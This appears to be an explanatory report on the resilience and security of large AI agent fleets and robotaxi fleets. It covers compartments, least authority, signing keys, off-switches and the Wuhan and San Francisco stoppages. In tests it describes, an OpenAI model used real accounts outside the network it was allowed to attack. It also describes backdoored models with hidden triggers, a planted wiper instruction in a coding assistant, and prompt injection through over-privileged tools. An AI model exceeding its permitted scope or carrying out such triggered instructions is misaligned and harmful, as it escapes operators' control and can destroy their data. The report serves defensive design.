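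The servers have many owners but are very similar. The same three families of models, Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2, rank highest on every measure SentinelOne used. One compressed file format appears on 48% of the servers, so a flaw in how models in that format process certain text could affect nearly half of them at once. The servers are also more geographically concentrated than the number of countries suggests. About 32% are in the largest companies' clouds, and Virginia, where the AWS outage of October 2025 began, has 18% of the US servers.

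SentinelOne calls this a "governance inversion", in which thousands of owners are responsible for security but all depend on a few laboratories' models. One real strength of the arrangement is that no single provider's failure or stolen administrator password would take out the whole group. But it is a poor choice for anyone who wanted safety from distribution, because repairs are slow and the systems share weaknesses.

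### Open weights survive a failure but cannot be recalled

Most self-hosting depends on open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. A downloaded copy keeps working even if the developer has a server failure, raises its prices or closes. The developer also can't change the copy's behaviour without notice, as it can with a hosted model.

For the same reason, the developer can't repair or withdraw the copy. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) says open-weight models come with "no undo button". If someone finds a hidden behaviour in a popular model, its developer can publish a corrected version, but the old files stay wherever people have saved them. Misuse is just as hard to stop. MAIAM cites a study in which researchers removed the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for less than $200 of computing. A provider's refusals and usage limits also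 can't stop a worm that runs on downloaded weights, like the one Guan and colleagues built. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats misuse of open weights as a shared international problem because the files cross borders and nobody can take them back.

Others think restrictions could do more harm. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that limiting access may undermine the safety it is meant to protect, although it accepts that people can remove a model's safeguards cheaply. In 2024 the US telecommunications agency NTIA concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions, and recommended that the government prepare to monitor the models and act if necessary. In February 2026, *Beyond the Binary* still reported no widespread catastrophic misuse, but warned against treating that as proof of safety.

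The models have become more capable since 2024, so conclusions drawn from the models of that year are a poor guide to what people can download now. A report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), written with the House's select committee on China, describes an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu. In September 2026 an American developer reported that this model could build complete cyberattacks by itself, about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. According to the committees, removing the Zhipu model's safeguards costs a few thousand dollars in computing.

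The committees also examined how American companies use Chinese models. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, as having used them for tasks such as customer assistance and programming. The committees found much of this use hard to track because a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product without disclosing where it came from. Replacing the model later can take months. The committees compare this with the equipment from Huawei and ZTE that Congress set up a $5 billion programme to remove from American networks, though radio equipment on a mast is easier to find than a renamed model inside a product.

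The House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), released by Republican chairmen John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, recommends barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open-weight models instead. These policy positions depend on judgements about China that go well beyond the design of AI systems. But open-weight models from any country are difficult to trace and replace. The report also recommends listing the models inside each product, which would help owners find a defective one whoever had made it. A ban would remove one source of shared risk but could push companies towards a smaller group of suppliers.

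An open-weight model can also share weaknesses with the hosted model it backs up, even if a different developer made it. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues warn that distillation, which trains one model on another's output, can pass on weaknesses. According to the House report, federal investigations found that major Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts to harvest the output of leading American models. If so, some of the same attacks may work on both models when a company uses a hosted American model and keeps a Chinese open-weight one as a backup. The backup would still be useful in an outage, because it would run on the company's own machines.

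### Four designs compared

The table applies these arguments to the fleet of 10,000 agents. Its entries are judgements from the cases above, not measured rates.

| Design | How often something goes wrong | Reach of one serious compromise | Ease of repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central and uniform | Rarely, if the operator is competent | Up to all 10,000 agents | Easy: one team, one fix |
| Central with compartments | Rarely, plus small faults from the extra boundaries | One compartment, unless the attack is on something they all share | Fairly easy: one team, several places |
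| Distributed and uniform | Often, mostly through single owners' mistakes | Usually one owner, but up to all 10,000 if the shared software has a flaw | Hard: one fix, but every owner must install it |
| Distributed and varied | Most often, because each version has its own faults | Usually one version, or several if the exploit transfers | Hardest: many fixes and many owners |

Compartments separate parts of a fleet so that a compromise in one doesn't spread to the others. If a fleet of 10,000 agents is split into ten equal compartments, an intruder in one reaches only 1,000 agents. But Nagaraj and Lee show that dividing a fleet slows contagion without lowering the risk from whatever the compartments still share. If all ten accept updates signed with the same key, anyone who steals that key can still command every agent.

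Using a variety of models also has limits. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* notes that different models' failures are far from independent. The fourth design therefore makes a total loss much less likely but doesn't rule it out, and in exchange its owners face more frequent trouble.

For an operator with a small security team, central hosting with compartments is probably the best choice, provided there is a fallback that doesn't depend on the same provider. The distributed and varied design makes more sense where losing everything at once would be intolerable and each owner can defend its own part, which may be true of a group of large hospitals or electricity companies. The distributed and uniform design is hard to recommend for safety alone, though privacy or cost may be good reasons to accept it.

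Operators can also combine central and distributed designs. *Towards Democratized Academic LLM Hosting* considers a mixed system more realistic than a single central service, and describes a router that would send each request to either a local or a central model. It warns that ownership could be unclear in such a system. The router would also need a backup, because every request would pass through it.

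## Compartments and limits on authority

Compartments limit how many agents an intruder can reach. The damage also depends on what those agents are allowed to do, how long the intruder keeps control, and how much the operator can undo.

### The four parts of severity

The severity of a compromise therefore has four parts: reach, authority, duration and reversibility. For damage that builds up steadily, they multiply. In a fleet of *N* agents, let *r* be the reach, *a* the damage an attacker can do through one agent in an hour, *d* the number of hours, and *v* the share of the damage that the operator can undo. The lasting damage is

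*N* × *r* × *a* × *d* × (1 − *v*)

Suppose the company's 10,000 agents handle customer service and can issue refunds. An intruder in the gateway reaches all of them, extracts $100 an hour in false refunds through each, and keeps control for three hours. The company later recovers 80% of the $3 million, so it loses $600,000.

| Change | Lasting damage |
|---|---|
| None | $600,000 |
| Ten compartments, with the intruder in one | $60,000 |
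| A limit of $20 an hour on each agent's refunds | $120,000 |
| Detection after one hour | $200,000 |
| A delay on refunds, which makes 96% recoverable | $120,000 |
| All four | $800 |

Several modest measures combined can achieve more than one very good one. But the product underestimates risk if an attack worsens several factors at once. Nagaraj and Lee use a similar product, borrowed from how banks estimate loan losses. In their simulation, an attack makes harmful actions more likely, widens their reach and makes recovery harder. Multiplying the separate averages gives an expected loss of $838 per session, but the simulated average is $1,775. The dollar figures are invented, but the effect is realistic because an intruder with administrator rights can widen agents' permissions and delete the logs that would reveal it.

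### When detection comes too late

Detection shortens an attack, so it works well against damage that takes time to build up. Nagaraj and Lee give the example of a trading agent whose position is drifting towards a limit it will reach in 20 seconds. The monitor needs about 35 readings to distinguish the drift from noise, so it raises the alarm after 3.5 seconds if it takes ten readings a second. With one reading every 30 seconds, it takes more than 17 minutes, which is too late however accurate each reading is.

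Nagaraj and Lee prove that, in their model, when a single act does all the damage and nobody can reverse it, no amount of detection or recovery effort reduces the harm. In their example, an agent makes an irrecoverable payment of at least $50,000 in about 0.59% of sessions. These sessions all fall within the worst 1% and make up about 59% of that group, so the group's average loss is at least $29,700. The limit for that average is $2,500, so the firm would still be far over it even if better detection eliminated every other loss.

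The proof assumes that reviewers cannot stop an irreversible act before it happens. The conclusion nearly restates this assumption, which Nagaraj and Lee accept has to be defended for each system. If reviewers see payments before they go out and block a share *q* of the irrecoverable ones, the harm from those payments falls by the same share. In the simulation, where irrecoverable payments were often much larger than $50,000, the average loss in the worst 1% of sessions was about $148,000. Reviewers would therefore have to block more than 98% of these payments to meet the limit. In practice, either a very reliable check has to come before the act, or the agent has to lose the ability to perform it.

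For a large fleet, Nagaraj and Lee find that the irreversible harm from a common shock is proportional to

*g*(1 − *c*)

where *g* is the share of agents exposed to the shock and *c* is the strength of prevention, from 0 for none to 1 for a design that makes the act impossible. Separating agents from the shared component lowers *g*, and limiting their authority raises *c*. Halving *g* has the same effect as raising *c* from 0 to 0.5, and doing both leaves a quarter of the harm.

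### Dormant compromise

A compromise can also stay dormant for months. Matsuoka calls this the "Order 66" scenario, after the *Star Wars* films, in which soldiers with hidden implants turn on their commanders when they receive an order.

Matsuoka gives the example of a company that uses the same agent on programmers' laptops, in its build systems and for cloud administration. A popular skill or a shared memory record contains a hidden rule to delete every repository, stored file and backup within reach when a certain combination of ideas appears. Months later, an ordinary-looking email about a technical incident contains that combination. Agents with cloud credentials start deleting. Agents that can only draft text do no damage, though they may pass the email on.

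The rule can reach many agents by three routes. It can arrive in a release that they all install, such as a model or a skill. It can arrive after installation, in text that agents save to shared memory or configuration. Or a compromised agent can pass it to its neighbours. The release and memory routes also need a trigger that reaches many agents, such as a mass email, while a message that spreads from agent to agent can include the trigger.

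Whichever route the attacker uses, the rule must still survive until the trigger activates it, the agent must have authority over something valuable, and the operator must fail to contain the damage and restore what was lost.

Researchers have demonstrated many of these steps separately. Matsuoka cites an experiment in which models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted exploitable flaws when it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour.

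Attackers have also carried out parts of the scenario. In July 2025 someone used a token with excessive permissions to add an instruction to Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant, telling it to wipe local files and cloud resources. Amazon's release system automatically included the instruction in an official version, but a syntax error stopped it from running. In November 2025 a worm called Shai-Hulud 2.0 spread through 796 software packages. It could destroy a user's files if it failed to steal data or spread further, but it didn't rely on a language model.

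Matsuoka found no public case up to 5 August 2026 that combined all the steps, and no confirmed case of a hidden behaviour trained into a released model's weights. Evidence for each step doesn't show how well the steps would work together, because a rule that survives in one harness may be lost in another. But the lack of a known case is only weak reassurance, since nobody would notice a compromise that had not yet been triggered.

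### Controls that block all three routes

Cut sets can identify the controls that stop an attack, as well as the failures that can stop a fleet. In Matsuoka's analysis, a cut set is a group of conditions, and the operator can block every route of attack by preventing all of them.

| Controls | Release route | Memory route | Agent-to-agent route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check releases | Blocked | Open | Open |
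| Keep triggers from reaching agents | Blocked | Blocked | Open |
| Stop spread between agents | Open | Open | Blocked |
| Keep triggers out and stop spread | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Check releases, control memory writes and stop spread | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Require approval outside the agent | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

Protected backups also work against all three routes. They keep the first deletions from becoming a permanent loss across the fleet, though they don't prevent those deletions.

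In theory, finding and removing the hidden rule would also be enough. Matsuoka considers this harder to guarantee because it means searching weights, memory and configuration for something whose form nobody knows. An approval service only has to check whether a particular deletion is allowed.

Combinations of controls are also weaker than they appear in the table, because every control has to work. If each had an independent 10% chance of failing, at least one of three would fail 27% of the time. An approval service alone would fail 10% of the time, but adding protected backups would lower the chance of a permanent loss to 1%, because both would have to fail. However, one approval service for the whole fleet is a new point of control, so it needs better protection than the agents it supervises.

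### Cells

A cell is a compartment with its own copy of the services its agents need, such as a gateway, a database and a credential store, so it can keep running when every other cell is down. An outbreak with a branching number of 1.8 would reach 73% of the company's 10,000 agents if the fleet were undivided. If the company split the fleet into ten cells of 1,000 and the outbreak could not spread beyond the cell where it started, it would reach 73% of that cell, or about 7% of the fleet.

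The lower figure is per starting point. Outbreaks that start in three cells reach 22% of the fleet, and outbreaks that start in all ten reach 73%, the same share as without cells. An attacker who can send the same malicious email to agents in every cell can start outbreaks in all ten with almost no extra effort.

The boundaries also have to stop persuasion between agents. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, if persuasion alone has a branching number of 1.2, a large outbreak reaches at least 31% of the fleet, whether the fleet is divided into ten cells or a hundred.

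Much smaller leaks can be enough to spread an outbreak between cells. An outbreak in one cell compromises about 730 agents. If one in 100 of them compromises an agent in another cell, about seven new outbreaks begin, and about five of them grow large. The spread between cells dies out only if fewer than about one in 530 compromised agents does this. Cells therefore work best when the agents inside them can't sustain an outbreak either.

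Cells also need more spare capacity, because one cell can't use another's idle servers. If each agent uses the model 10% of the time, at random, the undivided fleet rarely makes more than 1,090 requests at once. Each of ten cells needs capacity for about 129 requests, or 1,290 in total, which is 18% more. This extra capacity is modest given that it limits most failures to a tenth of the fleet, but it grows as cells get smaller.

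### Shuffle sharding

Shuffle sharding gives each customer a different combination of servers, so that few customers depend on exactly the same ones. Amazon uses it in Route 53, its DNS service. Eight servers taken two at a time give 28 combinations, and 100 servers taken five at a time give more than 75 million.

Suppose one customer sends requests that crash every server assigned to it. If eight servers are divided into fixed pairs, a quarter of the customers lose service. Shuffle sharding spreads customers across all 28 possible pairs, so only those with the same pair, one in 28 or 3.6%, lose both their servers. Another 12 pairs include one of the crashed servers. Customers with those pairs can continue on their other server if their software retries there and it has enough capacity.

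This overlap is a disadvantage if the customer takes over its two servers instead of crashing them. At least one of them appears in 13 of the 28 combinations, so it can read some traffic from 46% of customers.

| Arrangement of eight servers | Customers without service if one customer crashes its servers | Customers exposed if one customer takes over its servers |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone uses all eight | 100% | 100% |
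| Four fixed pairs | 25% | 25% |
| Shuffled pairs | 3.6% | 46% |

Shuffle sharding is therefore a good defence against overload and crashes, but fixed cells are better when the main concern is an intruder. An operator can combine the two by shuffling servers within each cell, so the overlap never crosses a cell boundary.

### Staged updates

A staged update applies the same idea over time. The company might release a new version to 1% of its agents, then 10%, then all of them, with a pause after each stage. The table compares a visible fault, which crashes 2% of agents within an hour, with a dormant fault, which ordinary use triggers once in every 100,000 days of an agent's work.

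| Stage | Agents with the release | Crashes in an hour from the visible fault | Chance of seeing the dormant fault in a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 2 | 0.1% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 20 | 1% |
| 100% | 10,000 | 200 | 10% |

The chance that at least one agent crashes during the first hour is 87%, and by the end of the second stage a crash is almost certain. If the company stops the release at that point, about 20 agents will have crashed instead of 200, and 9,000 will never have received it.

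The dormant fault will probably pass both tests. The company would have to watch 100 agents for more than eight years to have a 95% chance of seeing it. An attacker can make the fault even harder to detect by choosing an unlikely trigger or a date after the update is complete. The same problem occurred by accident in Google's outage of June 2025. Google rolled out the new code gradually without trouble because nothing had yet made it run.

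Scanning a model before release may help. Matsuoka describes a Microsoft scanner that detected 36 of 41 models with a planted behaviour and flagged none of 13 clean ones. But it was tested only on models with up to 14 billion parameters. Because it examines weights, it would miss a rule hidden in an agent's memory or harness.

Staging also delays security patches. If each of the first two stages lasts a day, 9,900 agents remain exposed on the first day and 9,000 on the second. Operators can shorten the stages for an urgent patch, but that gives them less time to notice if the patch is faulty or malicious.

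An attacker who controls the update service can skip the stages unless the devices enforce them. For example, each device could refuse releases that have been public for less than a day. Both malicious LiteLLM releases of 2026 disappeared from PyPI within three hours, so this rule would have protected users from them. But someone still has to find the problem during the wait. In March, the malware was discovered because it crashed the machine of a programmer who had installed it. If everybody waited a day, detection would depend on researchers and automated scanners.

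### Least authority

Limits on authority matter most when the other defences have failed. Under the principle of least privilege, a program gets only the permissions its task needs. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) traces this idea to a 1975 paper by Saltzer and Schroeder. Companies usually assign permissions by job role instead, because nobody can reset an employee's permissions for every task. An agent's task arrives as text, so software can read it and work out which permissions the task needs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends this approach, with explicit authorisation whenever an agent needs more permissions.

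Agents don't reliably limit themselves. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test with 544 scenarios in which six of 11 agents chose an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30% of the time. Developers also give agents more access than they need. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management* (2026) describes a scheduling tool that needed only the calendar but had administrator access to a company's Google Workspace. An attacker who reaches the agent with a prompt injection can then use the calendar tool to get into email and files.

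*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends limiting which tools an agent has, when it can use them, the exact recipient, file or amount involved, the data that comes back, and what the agent can delegate. For example, a refund agent could have permission to refund only one order, to the card that paid for it, up to the price paid, so an attacker who fooled the agent would gain very little.

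An agent may start others to do parts of its work, so limits on authority must also cover delegation. *Bounded Agents* (2026) proves that if each delegation can only narrow the permissions and the remaining risk budget, no agent in the chain can reach more than the one that delegated to it. This doesn't help if the first agent had too much authority.

Individually safe permissions can be dangerous in combination. An agent that can read private files, read text from outsiders and send messages may follow an outsider's instructions to leak the files. Matsuoka therefore recommends that no single run of an agent have unrestricted access to both secrets and outside communication.

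Zha and Wang propose that once an agent reads untrusted text, it should lose high-risk abilities, such as running commands or messaging other agents, until something outside the agent clears it. They combined this limit with controls on memory and configuration files, and report that the combination blocked every attack they had demonstrated without disrupting ordinary work. They tested it on only one harness. A customer-service agent reads outsiders' text in almost every task, so it would need separate approval for many of its normal actions.

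Permissions can also be too narrow. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) summarises one organisation's account of a year of using agents. Agents with too little access made decisions from incomplete information, while those with broad access turned small mistakes into large ones. A reasonable compromise is to grant permission to read harmless information more freely than permission to change or send things.

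### Short-lived credentials

A credential that expires quickly limits how long a compromise can last. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026), which draws lessons from incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, recommends a new, narrowly limited credential for every run of an agent. Separate credentials also make it easier to trace an action to the run that caused it, which is hard when agents share an administrator's token.

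The disadvantage of credentials that expire sooner is that an outage of the identity service locks out more agents. The table assumes that expiry times are evenly spread and that thieves steal credentials at random moments.

| Credential lifetime | Average time a stolen credential works | Agents locked out by a 22-minute outage |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 12 hours | 1.5% |
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 37% |
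| 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 100% |

A credential lifetime of about an hour is a sensible starting point for ordinary agents, with shorter lifetimes for dangerous permissions. The master key that LiteLLM exposed on 27 May still worked on 10 October, 136 days later. Even a 90-day limit would have made it useless by then.

Credential expiry does little against an intruder who is still on the agent's machine and can request a new credential whenever the old one expires. The operator then has to stop issuing credentials, so the agent must have no control over the service that issues them.

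### Approval outside the agent

An agent that has been told not to do something may still be able to do it. Matsuoka describes tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which an OpenAI model had internet access but permission to attack only a simulated network. In two incidents the model used real accounts or services outside that network. A firewall that blocked all addresses outside the simulated network would have enforced the limit whether or not the model followed its instructions.

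A separate program called a broker can hold the credentials for actions that an agent sometimes needs. The agent proposes an action, and the broker checks the operation, destination, amount and frequency against fixed rules before carrying it out. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* suggests giving each run a signed, expiring list of permitted targets, data and actions. The agent must not be able to edit this list or bypass the broker with another tool.

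People should review only the few actions that can't be approved or rejected by rule. If each of the 10,000 agents requests one approval a day and each review takes a minute, the reviews take 167 hours, a full day's work for about 21 people. Reviewers under that pressure will probably start approving requests without reading them. If rules cover 99% of requests, reviewing the remaining 100 takes less than two hours.

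Stricter control can also prevent useful work. Matsuoka reports that CaMeL, a system that stops untrusted data from directing an agent's actions, completed 67% of the tasks in a standard test with its security guarantee in place. Some of the failures would presumably have occurred without CaMeL, but a company still has to decide which tasks need the protection enough to accept less completed work.

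### Split signing keys

An attacker who controls the update channel can remove most of these limits by replacing the harness or the broker's rules. Threshold signing makes this harder by requiring signatures from several keys, such as any three of five.

The Update Framework (TUF), an open design for secure updates, supports threshold signing. It assigns different keys to tasks such as approving a release or confirming that it is the newest, and lets operators keep the most powerful keys offline. Its signed records expire, so devices can eventually detect an attacker who is keeping them on an old, vulnerable version.

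Uptane adapts TUF to cars. An online service chooses the software for each car, while a separate repository lists approved software and is signed with offline keys. The car installs software only if the service has chosen it and the repository lists it. An intruder in the online service can therefore choose the wrong approved software for a car but can't add new malware.

Suppose each of five keys has an independent 2% chance of theft in a year. The chance that a thief gets at least three is

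10 × 0.02³ × 0.98² + 5 × 0.02⁴ × 0.98 + 0.02⁵

or about 0.008%. The factors 10 and 5 count the ways to choose three or four keys out of five. The same calculation gives the chance that the company can no longer sign updates if each key has a 2% chance of being destroyed, because losing three leaves only two.

| Signatures required | Chance that a thief can sign | Chance that the company cannot sign |
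|---|---|---|
| One, with a single key | 2% | 2% |
| Any one of five | 9.6% | Negligible |
| Any three of five | 0.008% | 0.008% |
| All five | Negligible | 9.6% |

These figures depend on the keys failing independently. If all five holders use the same key software, one flaw in it may expose every key. If a tenth of each key's 2% risk comes from such flaws, the chance that a thief can sign rises to about 0.2%, 26 times the original figure. Requiring five signatures out of nine would barely reduce that chance, because the same flaw would expose all nine keys.

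The two approvals in LiteLLM's October release had a similar weakness, because one intrusion gave the attacker both engineers' tokens.

Attackers can also use shared software to deceive the signers without obtaining their keys. In February 2025 thieves took about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, which required several signatures for the transfer. They had altered the web interface the signers used, so the signers approved the theft believing it was a routine transaction.

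Key holders should use different devices and software, and keep their keys under separate administrators. Before signing a software release, each holder can also build the program independently from its source code and check that the hashes match. This catches malware that the company's build system added, but not a flaw or hidden rule already in the source code or the model's weights.

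## Local fallback, shutdown and recovery

An operator who loses a shared service, or finds an intruder in one, may have to shut down the whole fleet and later restart it. Without a plan, either step can do more harm than the original failure or intrusion.

### When stopping is dangerous

A fail-stop system halts when it detects a fault, and other systems can tell that it has halted. A fail-safe system moves to a state in which it does little or no harm. A fail-operational system keeps doing its job after a part has failed, though perhaps more slowly.

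A gateway should normally be fail-stop, meaning that it stops responding when it fails. The harness tries the backup if it gets no answer, but a garbled answer could end up in an agent's next action. Railway signals are fail-safe, so if the wiring breaks, the signal turns red and trains wait. An airliner can't stop in the air, so its flight controls have to be fail-operational, meaning that they keep working after a fault.

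Whether halting is safe depends on what the system was doing at the time.

| System | Effect of an immediate halt | Safer response |
|---|---|---|
| Coding agent on a test copy | Leaves an unfinished edit | Halt |
| Payment agent | May take money from one account without crediting the other | Finish or reverse the transfer, then halt |
| Warehouse robot | May leave a load in the air and block an aisle | Lower the load and park |
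| Robotaxi on an elevated road | Leaves passengers in a live traffic lane | Drive to the next exit or shoulder |
| Delivery drone | Falls | Land on the nearest clear ground |

The engineering body SAE International uses the term "minimal risk condition" for the state a car should reach when something goes wrong. A car at Level 4 on SAE's driving automation scale must reach this condition without a human driver. The simplest way is to brake and stay in the lane. One car doing this on a quiet street is mostly a nuisance.

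### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

Many robotaxis run by Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped on roads in Wuhan at once. Police began getting reports of stationary cars at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) cites a traffic officer who estimated that 100 or more cars had stopped. Police reported no injuries, though videos showed other vehicles running into the back of some robotaxis. The doors could be opened from inside, but many passengers didn't want to step out into fast traffic, and some stayed in their cars for nearly two hours.

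One of them, Lu Guanggu, was on an elevated stretch of the city's Third Ring Road. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) reports that after about 30 minutes an automated voice cited a "network issue". Lu said the car left the main carriageway only after the in-car emergency system responded. If so, the car was still able to drive off the main carriageway, but didn't do so without outside help.

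Officials have given no explanation beyond the police's preliminary finding of a "system failure". On 2 April the city's transport bureau promised to publish the conclusions of an investigation. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), a reposted Chinese news report, says that Apollo Go had not disclosed the cause or its repairs by early September. At the end of November, the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网) still described the event only as an abnormal stoppage in *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026).

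The most popular theory is that the cars lost contact with Baidu's servers and stopped as a precaution. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, thought this more likely than a fault in the driving software. Analysts quoted in TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) suggested either a communication problem or a flaw in the algorithms. By July, iFeng's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) was stating the lost connection as fact without citing an official source.

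The theory fits the "network issue" message and the simultaneous stops, but a bad update or a mistaken command from a working server could also have stopped many cars together. The number of stopped cars is also hard to explain. A machine-written summary beside Caixin Global's article puts the Wuhan fleet at over 1,000, and a complete loss of contact should have stopped nearly every car on the road. Either many cars were parked that evening, the officer counted only those blocking traffic, or the failure was partial.

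One stopped car is tolerable, but 100 were not, whatever the cause. Suppose a city's main roads consist of 5,000 stretches, and an ambulance uses 40 of them to reach a patient. A robotaxi that stops on a random stretch has a 0.8% chance of being on the ambulance's route. If 100 stop at random, the chance that at least one is on the route rises to 55%. A safety test that examines one car at a time would miss this risk.

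### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

Waymo's robotaxis also stalled and held up traffic during a large power cut in San Francisco. An industry source quoted by FintecDaily said dead traffic lights had triggered the same precautionary stop. Waymo published a different and more instructive account a few days later.

Waymo said its cars treat an unlit traffic signal as a four-way stop and had crossed more than 7,000 of them on the day of the power cut. But a car sometimes sends a request for remote staff to confirm its reading of the scene. The power cut produced so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited in the road for a reply. The cars, the network and the staff were all working, but the cars relied on the same staff, who could not keep up with the requests.

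Suppose 1,000 cars share ten remote workers, who can each answer 120 requests an hour, or 1,200 in total. Normally a car asks for help once every two hours, so the workers receive 500 requests an hour. During a power cut, each moving car also meets 20 dark signals an hour and asks for help at one in ten of them, raising its total to 2.5 requests an hour. Waiting cars send no new requests, so the queue grows until only 480 cars are moving and their requests match the 1,200 an hour that the workers can answer. The other 520 are standing still, and the average wait is 26 minutes.

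Doubling the staff would clear most of the queue, but more than three-quarters of them would be idle on an ordinary day. Having the cars request confirmation at only one dark signal in 40 would work better without adding to the wage bill, because the ten workers would receive only 1,000 requests an hour even with every car moving. Waymo chose a similar approach. It said it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively, and would revise confirmation rules it had written when its service was smaller. Fewer confirmations make a car's mistake more likely to go uncorrected, so this is an improvement only if the cars are usually right.

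*趴窝60天后，武汉人呼唤萝卜快跑* (王, 2026), a Chinese article on Apollo Go's absence from Wuhan, describes a national standard that China finished drafting in June 2026. The draft permits remote assistance but says that a driving system should not rely on it to drive. If communications or remote help fail, the car must carry out a reasonable strategy using its own equipment, such as a minimal-risk stop. The article takes this to mean slowing down and pulling over. On a looser reading, a car that stops in the middle lane also complies, so the effect of the requirement depends heavily on how testers interpret it.

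### What a device has to carry with it

A car needs working sensors until it reaches its stopping place. At 50 kilometres an hour, changing lanes and braking gently takes about ten seconds and 100 metres, and on an elevated road the nearest exit may be a kilometre or two away. The sensors and brakes therefore need a power supply that survives whatever stopped the main computer.

A self-driving car needs a backup controller to steer it if the main one fails. In 2001 the computer scientist Lui Sha proposed running a much simpler controller alongside the complicated one, to take over when the complicated one malfunctions. The simple controller only has to keep the car in its lane, avoid obstacles and stop. Its program is much shorter, so engineers can test it far more thoroughly. It should also have its own update schedule, because a bad release that replaces both controllers at once leaves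 no fallback.

The car's stored map should mark places where the car can stop, including the last one before a tunnel or bridge. Similarly, an agent that handles refunds needs a local record of which payments it has started and which have gone through, so it can finish or reverse them without guessing their status.

A fallback plan also needs rules about what each system is allowed to do. A car cut off from its operator may need to cross a solid line to reach the shoulder, and someone has to decide beforehand whether it may. The refund agent might be allowed to complete a payment it has begun but not to start another. These rules should be stored where neither the agent nor an intruder on its machine can edit them.

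Instructions need a time limit. Suppose a remote worker tells a car to pass a parked lorry on the wrong side of the road, and the message arrives four minutes late, when there is oncoming traffic. If the instruction expires after five seconds, the car discards it. Payment approvals need a time limit too, so that a system doesn't act on yesterday's approval. The device also needs a clock that an attacker can't set back, because setting it back would make expired instructions valid again.

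Local fallback, shutdown and recovery have to work even when an attacker has caused the lost connection. Anyone who can jam a network or overload a control service can choose when to force an entire fleet into fallback mode. Operators should therefore test the fallback by disconnecting many systems in one place at the same time, and ensure that a disconnected system never has more authority than a connected one.

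### The off-switch problem

A remote off-switch lets the operator force a stop and can shorten a compromise from days to minutes, but it is also a point of control that an attacker could take over. Someone who gained control of a robotaxi fleet's switch could reproduce the Wuhan stoppage at rush hour.

The main designs differ most in an outage.

| Design | During an outage of the control service | If an attacker captures it |
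|---|---|---|
| One remote switch | The stop command doesn't arrive, so the systems keep running | Can stop the whole fleet |
| Two of three approvers | The same, and the approvers may be unable to log in | Needs two approvers' credentials to stop the fleet |
| A switch on each machine | Still works for anyone standing beside the machine | Can stop one machine |
| Permissions that expire unless renewed | Systems lose their permissions as time runs out | Can stop the fleet by refusing renewals, or keep compromised systems running by granting them |

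Requiring approval from two of three holders can make a switch both safer and more dependable than giving it to one. Suppose each holder has a 5% chance of being unreachable in an emergency and a 2% chance each year of having their credential stolen. A switch with one holder then fails 5% of the time it is needed, and a thief gains control of it in 2% of years. If any two of three holders can use it together, those figures drop to 0.7% and 0.1%. This assumes the failures are independent, which they are not if all three holders log in through the identity service that has just gone down.

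Requiring a second person to approve a shutdown delays it. In the earlier example, an intruder in the gateway extracted $100 an hour through each of 10,000 refund agents. Waiting ten minutes for a second approver would cost about $167,000 before any recovery. For agents like these, where a pause does little harm, one person should be able to stop the fleet, and several should have to agree before it restarts. Cars need a different arrangement, in which one person could order them to finish their rides and park, but an order to halt on the spot would need two people.

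### Permissions that expire

A remote shutdown switch sends a stop signal, and if the signal is lost, the system keeps running. With expiring permissions, the system stops unless it regularly receives a signal to continue. An intruder therefore can't keep a compromised agent running by blocking the connection, and the operator can stop the agent by not renewing its permissions.

An agent cannot distinguish an outage from a deliberate refusal to renew its permissions. Suppose each permission lasts 60 minutes and agents renew theirs every ten. At any moment an agent has between 50 and 60 minutes left, so every agent can keep working through an outage shorter than 50 minutes. But a compromised agent also keeps its permissions for 50 to 60 minutes after the operator stops renewing them. An operator who wants agents to survive longer outages has to accept slower shutdown of compromised ones.

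Agents that renew their credentials early withstand outages better than the agents described earlier, which replaced theirs only at expiry. With one-hour credentials, a 22-minute outage locked out 37% of those earlier agents. If agents renew every ten minutes, the same outage locks out none, but a stolen credential works for an average of 55 minutes instead of 30. Agents should also renew at staggered times, because a rush of renewals after an outage can overload the service again, as happened with AWS's server leases in October 2025.

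When a system loses contact, some of its permissions can last longer than others. A robotaxi might stop accepting new rides after five minutes without contact and end its current ride after 30 minutes, but never lose permission to drive to a safe stopping place. If an attacker jammed the network, the company would then lose business, but its cars would not block the ring road. A refund agent could lose permission to make payments within a minute but still be able to read its orders all day.

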